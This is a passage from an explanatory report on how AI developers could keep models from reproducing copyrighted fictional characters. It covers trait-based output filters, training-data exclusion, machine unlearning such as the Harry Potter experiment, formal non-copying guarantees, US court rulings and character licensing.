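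A model could write a new case for the Poirot of 1920 for an American user, but a British user would have to wait until the copyright expires there. A company that applied the latest expiry date everywhere would be safer, but it would refuse many lawful requests. Details that come from a film, such as Harry Potter's blue eyes, need their own entries because the film's copyright expires on a different date from the book's and often has a different owner.

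The filter then needs a rule for combinations. One possibility is to give each trait points according to how unusual it is in the genre, and to flag a text only when the total passes a threshold. For Maureen Tull, the points might be:

| Trait | Points |
|---|---|
| Divorced, drinks, distrusts the police | 0 |
| The name Maureen Tull | 0 |
| Former piano tuner | 1 |
| Deaf in her left ear | 1 |
| Says "You've gone flat" | 1 |
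| Plays dominoes with her former husband above his chip shop | 2 |
| Strikes a tuning fork when she stops believing a witness | 3 |
| Says something wrong and waits for the witness to correct her | 3 |

With a threshold of six, the hard-drinking detective scores zero and passes. So does an ordinary detective with Tull's name. A Nora Quill who once tuned pianos and is deaf in one ear, but questions witnesses in the usual way, scores two. A Quill with all of Tull's habits scores 11, whatever she is called. These results match the legal predictions for each version, but only because the points were chosen with those predictions in mind. A developer would have to set the points by counting traits in human-written detective novels, then test the threshold on the few decided cases.

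The threshold should also vary by country. In the European Union, a single three-point trait might justify a closer look because of the Court of Justice's furniture test. In Japan, the list would have to point to particular passages or pictures instead.

The filter should add up points over a whole conversation but count each trait only once. Otherwise a chatbot would reach the threshold just by repeating the catchphrase "You've gone flat" six times.

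A trait list also lets the developer revise a scene, which is better than refusing to write it. The program can ask the model to rewrite the scene without the tuning fork and the deliberate mistakes, then score it again. Specific instructions of this kind worked for pictures. False alarms also do less harm, since a user whose own detective happens to resemble Tull gets a slightly different scene instead of a refusal.

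The trait list fails on parody. Alice Randall's *The Wind Done Gone* would score very high on a list of traits from *Gone with the Wind*, yet an appeals court allowed its publication. A filter therefore can't rely on a high score alone. It also has to check whether the text mocks or criticises the original, or differs from it enough to count as pastiche. Pastiche was one of the two things that Scharrenberg and Sun's system judged least accurately.

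European law already requires websites that host uploads to leave room for exceptions such as parody, and Germany's 160-character presumption is one way of doing it. A chatbot company could likewise allow requests for obvious parodies and review them only if the owner complains. Some users would ask for "a parody" and get a straight imitation. On a general chatbot, where few requests involve famous characters, that would probably do less harm than blocking real parodies. On a role-play service, where imitation is the main product, the company would have reason to check more requests before allowing them.

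Someone also has to write the lists of traits. Owners know their characters best, but a developer who accepted their lists unchecked would end up blocking stock elements. Each trait needs the kind of check that Judge Kernodle gave Eleanor the Mustang, which requires a lot of reading for a long series.

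## Choosing, removing and licensing training data

A filter has to catch characters that the model has already learned. Developers can also change what a model learns by changing its training data, or try to remove what a trained model has learned.

### Leaving out the novel

If a developer left every Maureen Tull novel out of the training data, the model could no longer recite them. It could still learn about the tuning fork from a review, the dominoes from a fan wiki, and her way of catching liars from a reader's complaint about it. The same is true of Harry Potter, since much of the composite character comes from such writing.

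Cohen formally describes what a developer would have to remove. A *copyright dependency graph* links every work to the later works that derive from it, and *scrubbing* a dataset of a novel means deleting everything the novel links to. For Harry Potter, that includes the sequels, film scripts, fan fiction, detailed plot summaries and transcripts of earlier chatbots playing Harry. Few of these texts carry a label, and a search for names would miss a renamed Harry. Scrubbing would also delete criticism and parody, which a model needs to discuss the books with people.

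*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with Spiderman. A developer could retrain an image model without any copyrighted picture of him and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing everything to do with spiders, comic books, human figures and the colours red and blue might work, but the model would also lose much that is unrelated to him.

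Removing every trace of a character from the training data doesn't stop a user from describing that character in a prompt. Wang and colleagues' model could imitate the voices of characters missing from its fine-tuning data when given a description and some catchphrases.

### Public-domain and openly licensed text

A developer could avoid choosing which novels to remove by training only on text that anyone may use. The best-documented example of this approach is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work. Bogen and colleagues show that it still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked, because some of the licensed pictures are personal photographs taken at places like Disney World. The photographers' licences don't cover Mickey himself, because the photographers had no rights in the character.

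Text has the same problem. Wikipedia and many fan wikis are openly licensed, and their articles retell the plots of modern novels and list the characters' traits. A model trained on them should be able to describe Harry Potter, but would be much less able to reproduce how he talks. The small model in *Anchored Decoding* may have picked up characters' names this way. Running CopyBench or a similar test on such a model would show how much it has learned about characters, but most published results are for models trained on ordinary web text and books.

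Strictly public-domain text contains far less about modern characters, but it still describes some of them. American judges' opinions are free to copy, so a model trained on them would learn James Bond's traits from Judge Ikuta's list in the Batmobile case. The limits of the public domain also differ by country, as they do for the early Poirot.

Cohen considers it unrealistic to collect enough clean text to pretrain a large general model. Fine-tuning is more promising because it can work with tens of thousands of examples, few enough for experts to check. But fine-tuning on a checked set doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it can make memorised books easier to extract.

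### Teaching a model to forget Harry Potter

Retraining a large model to remove one book is extremely expensive, so researchers have tried to change the trained model instead. The best-known attempt is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove knowledge of Rowling's books from a small version of Meta's Llama 2.

Eldan and Russinovich explain why the obvious way to make a model forget the novels, running training backwards to penalise it whenever it correctly predicts their next word, works badly. If Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mostly teaches the model to forget what follows "my name is". In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, making "Ron" less likely just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer.

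They wanted the model to predict what it would have predicted without the books, and they estimated this in two ways. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to write about Harry. A language model gives every possible next token a score before turning the scores into probabilities. Eldan and Russinovich compared the two models' scores and calculated

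generic score = original score − 5 × max(0, further-trained score − original score)

Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the further-trained copy, while "her" scores 6 in both. The generic score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × (12 − 10) = 0. The score for "her" stays at 6, which is now the higher of the two.

This fails when the original model already scores "Ron" so highly that more training hardly raises the score. So they also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggest ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. They put the substitutes into the text, recorded the original model's predictions for the altered text, and combined these with the formula. They then fine-tuned the model to give the generic predictions in response to Rowling's words.

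The fine-tuning took about one hour on one graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the original training. Before fine-tuning, the most likely word after "Harry Potter studies" was "magic", at 22%. Afterwards, its probability was zero to four decimal places. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model described a British actor, writer and director. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, its familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on general tests dropped only slightly. Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they could "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content".

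The researchers did find a few leaks. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and knew the insult "Mudblood". They described the leaks as information one could learn from Wikipedia, and suspected that the model had picked it up from writing about the wider Harry Potter world, such as the merchandise and the theme park, which their training text did not cover.

They published the model and invited people to test it. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tested it with ten prompts on a 2019 iMac. Two answers named Harry Potter, though one credited the books to Terry Pratchett and the other to Michael Scott. Two more came close, including one about a villain called Voldemar Grunther. A request for a story about a boy who lived under the stairs produced Timmy, an ordinary child who finds a hidden passage in his house.

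Ten prompts are enough to disprove the claim of complete erasure, but they provide little evidence about copying. Saying that "muggle" is a word from the Harry Potter books does not infringe copyright, and the Timmy story would probably be lawful too. An extra prompt gave a more revealing result. When asked for a story about "the boy who lived", the model continued the phrase with "in the cupboard", a detail of Harry's childhood that the user had not mentioned. A renamed copy of Harry begins with the model adding details like this.

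### Why unlearning is hard to test

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals of "unlearning". *Removal* means that certain data no longer affect the model's weights. For a large language model, retraining without the data is the only sure way to achieve this. *Suppression* makes the model less likely to produce certain outputs, whatever its weights contain. Eldan and Russinovich's method is suppression, since it fine-tuned a model that had already learned the material.

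Removing a character from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will never generate it, and suppressing it in the outputs doesn't remove it from the system. CommonCanvas was trained without the Disney pictures and still drew Mickey. A filter that suppresses Spiderman has to recognise him, so a developer who removed him from the model and used such a filter would still have to keep information about him elsewhere in the system. A filter that blocks pictures resembling one image of Mickey may miss pictures resembling another, and a broader filter might block other cartoon mice.

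Researchers usually test unlearning on the text they tried to remove. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed books one after another, as a company would have to if copyright owners kept complaining. They used ten out-of-copyright books in place of protected ones, starting with *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. On Mistral 7B they stopped after six books, because many of the methods had ruined the model's general ability by then. They measured success by how few words the model's continuations shared with the originals, and treated less overlap as more "transformative", so a faithful retelling in new words would count as a success.

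In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed that the usual measures of unlearning could show that a model had forgotten a novel while showing almost no change on fan fiction based on it. To check this more widely, they briefly fine-tuned a model on the text to be forgotten, collected other text to which the model then assigned a higher probability, and altered that text to move it further from the original. After unlearning, they ran the same measures on the text to be forgotten and the related text. The two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1% of cases, usually because the model had forgotten the related text less well.

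The 61.1% figure covers toxic comments and text about biological weapons as well as a fantasy novel, and the related text was machine-generated, so it doesn't measure how well models retain characters after unlearning. But it fits Scharrenberg and Sun's result that unlearning reduced shared wording more than it reduced similarity in style and content.

The results of unlearning also depend on which text is used to make the model forget. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write textbook chapters about Harry Potter for readers from primary school to PhD level. They then used either sentences from these chapters or excerpts from the novels to make two models forget Harry Potter. The textbook sentences consistently gave a better balance between forgetting Harry Potter and keeping general skills. This would fit with models learning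 Harry largely from writing about him, but it may also reflect the test, a multiple-choice quiz about the books, since quiz questions are more like a textbook than a novel. None of these studies tested whether readers would recognise a renamed Harry in a new scene written by the unlearned model.

### Would the output exist without the work?

Some researchers have tried to define copying by whether the model would have produced the same output if it had never seen the work, rather than by comparing texts.

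In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed *near access-freeness*, which borrows the legal idea that nobody can copy a work they had no access to. For each protected work, imagine a "safe" model trained without it. The real model is near access-free if, for any prompt, it is at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the safe model to give any particular answer. It follows that

P(real model copies the work) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> × P(safe model copies the work)

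If *k* is 3 and the safe model copies the work once in a billion answers, the real model copies it at most eight times in a billion.

Cohen proves that this is not enough. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a user can collect a little of a book with each question and eventually assemble all of it. In another of Cohen's constructions, a prompt containing only a book's unprotected ideas makes the model output the complete text, even though the model comes from an algorithm meant to guarantee near access-freeness. These are specially built worst cases, and Cohen accepts that the method may still be useful in practice.

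Cohen's alternative, *clean-room protection*, takes its name from engineers who design a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. It considers the user as well as the model. A user is blameless if they would have at most a *β* chance of ending up with a copy when using a model trained on data scrubbed of everything stemming from the novel. The training method gives clean-room protection if every blameless user's chance of copying with the real model is at most some small number *κ*.

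One way to achieve this is *differential privacy*, which adds randomness during training so that no single item in the data can change the result much. The strength of the limit depends on a number *ε*. Leaving out one item changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, apart from a tiny allowance that the calculations here ignore. If the data draw on *N* copyrighted works, Cohen proves that

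*κ* = (*e*<sup>*ε*</sup>*N* + 1)*β*

With 10,000 works, an *ε* of 1 and a *β* of one in a billion, the chance of copying is at most about one in 37,000.

The proof requires a *golden* dataset, in which at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. Training data about famous characters breaks this condition. Rowling's second novel stems from her first, so a golden dataset could include only one of her seven Harry Potter novels, and no plot summaries or fan fiction based on it. If 20 items stem from the first novel, the factor for that novel rises from *e* to *e*<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million. Multiplying a one-in-a-billion risk by that factor guarantees only that the chance of copying is at most about one half.

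In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) propose a simpler rule for deciding what infringes. Under their *counterfactual* criterion, an output infringes a work if the model could not have generated that output without the work in its training data. They were concerned about imitations of an author's style, which usually don't infringe under the substantial similarity test.

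This rule causes a problem when a character appears in more than one novel. Suppose a model trained on two Maureen Tull novels writes a new scene in which Tull strikes her tuning fork at a lying witness. If either novel were removed from the training data, the model could still have learned Tull from the other. Under this rule, the scene therefore infringes neither novel, and the author loses control of her character by writing a sequel.

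Near access-freeness fails in a similar way if the developer removes only the first novel from the safe model's data. The safe model might then write Tull in 40% of its answers when asked for her. With *k* = 1, the real model may do so in up to 80%, so the guarantee gives no useful protection. Cohen's scrubbing avoids this by removing the second novel as well, but somebody has to know which works derive from the first, which is easy for a sequel but hard for thousands of fan stories.

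Liang and Lu show that the effect grows with the amount of writing. If highly original works are rare enough, nearly everything a model can generate eventually becomes permissible, because the model could always have learned it from another source. The rule would give the most famous characters the least protection. Under copyright law, however, copying Harry from a fan wiki is still copying Rowling. The legal scholars Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann make the same objection to near access-freeness, since a defendant can't escape liability by showing that another source would have supplied the same material.

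The rule can also be too strict. If one novel were a model's only source for the idea of a detective who used to tune pianos, any story the model wrote using that idea would infringe under the rule, even though copyright does not protect ideas.

Bogen and colleagues warn against relying on a model retrained without the plaintiff's novel as evidence of independent creation, because other copies and adaptations of the novel are probably still in the data. Two models trained on identical data can also give quite different answers.

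### What American courts have said about training

American judges have mostly decided whether training is lawful separately from whether a particular output infringes. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also a federal judge in California, ruled for Meta, which had trained on books too, because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought authors with better evidence would often win. Neither ruling was about a model writing new scenes with an author's characters.

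The first appellate ruling came on September 29, 2026, in a dispute over Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had trained its own research tool on material based on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. In February 2025, according to the ABA Journal, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his decision in an opinion by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

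Ross's tool was not generative, as Sterne Kessler noted, and it competed directly with Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, though lawyers expect the parties in such cases to test its reasoning. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger matters much more for a one-sentence summary of the law than for a novel, so even a reversal on that point would do little to help a company that trained on fiction.

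Judge Stein's decision on OpenAI's training will be more relevant, but even a ruling against OpenAI would not remove any character from a model already in use.

### Licensing a character

Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross had harmed the new market for licensing AI training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* (2026). Both California judges had rejected similar arguments from authors. If other courts accept this argument, every licence a publisher sells will make unlicensed training harder to defend.

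A licence to train a model on a novel does not in itself permit the use of the novel's characters. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per title to let an AI company train on their books for three years. According to the Authors Guild, the terms barred the model from repeating more than 200 words in a row. That limit restricts literal copying but would not stop a chatbot from playing the main character in new dialogue.

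In December 2025, three months after its letter to Character.AI, Disney agreed to the largest character licence so far, allowing OpenAI's video generator Sora and the image generator in ChatGPT to depict more than 200 Disney characters for three years. The deal excluded actors' faces and voices, and Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and press reports said that the deal had collapsed before any money changed hands. The licence covered only images and video, so it would not have settled who may write Darth Vader's side of a conversation. Disney's pending purchase from Character.AI does not settle that either.

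A licence for a text character has to state what it covers. Warner Bros. lost the Sam Spade case partly because its contract didn't mention characters. A Harry Potter chatbot that draws on both the novels and the films may need permission from Rowling and from the film studio. Those permissions don't cover Captain Kirk if a user brings him into the chat, since his owner hasn't agreed to the use. Sherlock Holmes wouldn't raise this problem because he is in the public domain.

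Licences also expire. If the developer trained the model on the licensed books, the character stays in the weights after the licence ends, and the developer has to try to remove it by unlearning. It may be safer to license the character for one product and put its description in the prompt, where the developer can delete it. Press reports said that the Disney deal barred OpenAI from training on Disney's works, which would have had a similar effect, although a general model has already learned Disney's best-known characters.

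A developer can also hire writers to invent characters and buy the rights outright. This costs less than the rights to a famous character, but the model may still give an original boy wizard Harry Potter's scar, so its output needs checking.

| Choice | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train on everything and filter the output | Checking every reply; false alarms | Courts may find the training unlawful; the model knows the characters |
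| Leave out the protected novels | Finding every copy; less good prose to learn from | The model learns the heroes from wikis, reviews and fan fiction |
| Leave out everything that stems from them | Tracing sources across the whole dataset; losing criticism and parody | Missed texts; users who describe the character themselves |
| Use only public-domain text | Far less text, most of it old | Works still protected in other countries; modern characters described in public documents |
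| Use openly licensed text as well | Checking licences; still much less text than the open web | Characters that the person granting the licence didn't own |
| Unlearn after training | Little computing for one book, but repeated removals can damage the model | Surviving traits and renamed copies that the usual tests miss |
| License the novels for training | A fee for each book | New scenes with the characters, unless the licence covers them |
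| License the characters | Fees and negotiations with each owner | Other owners' characters; knowledge that outlasts the licence |
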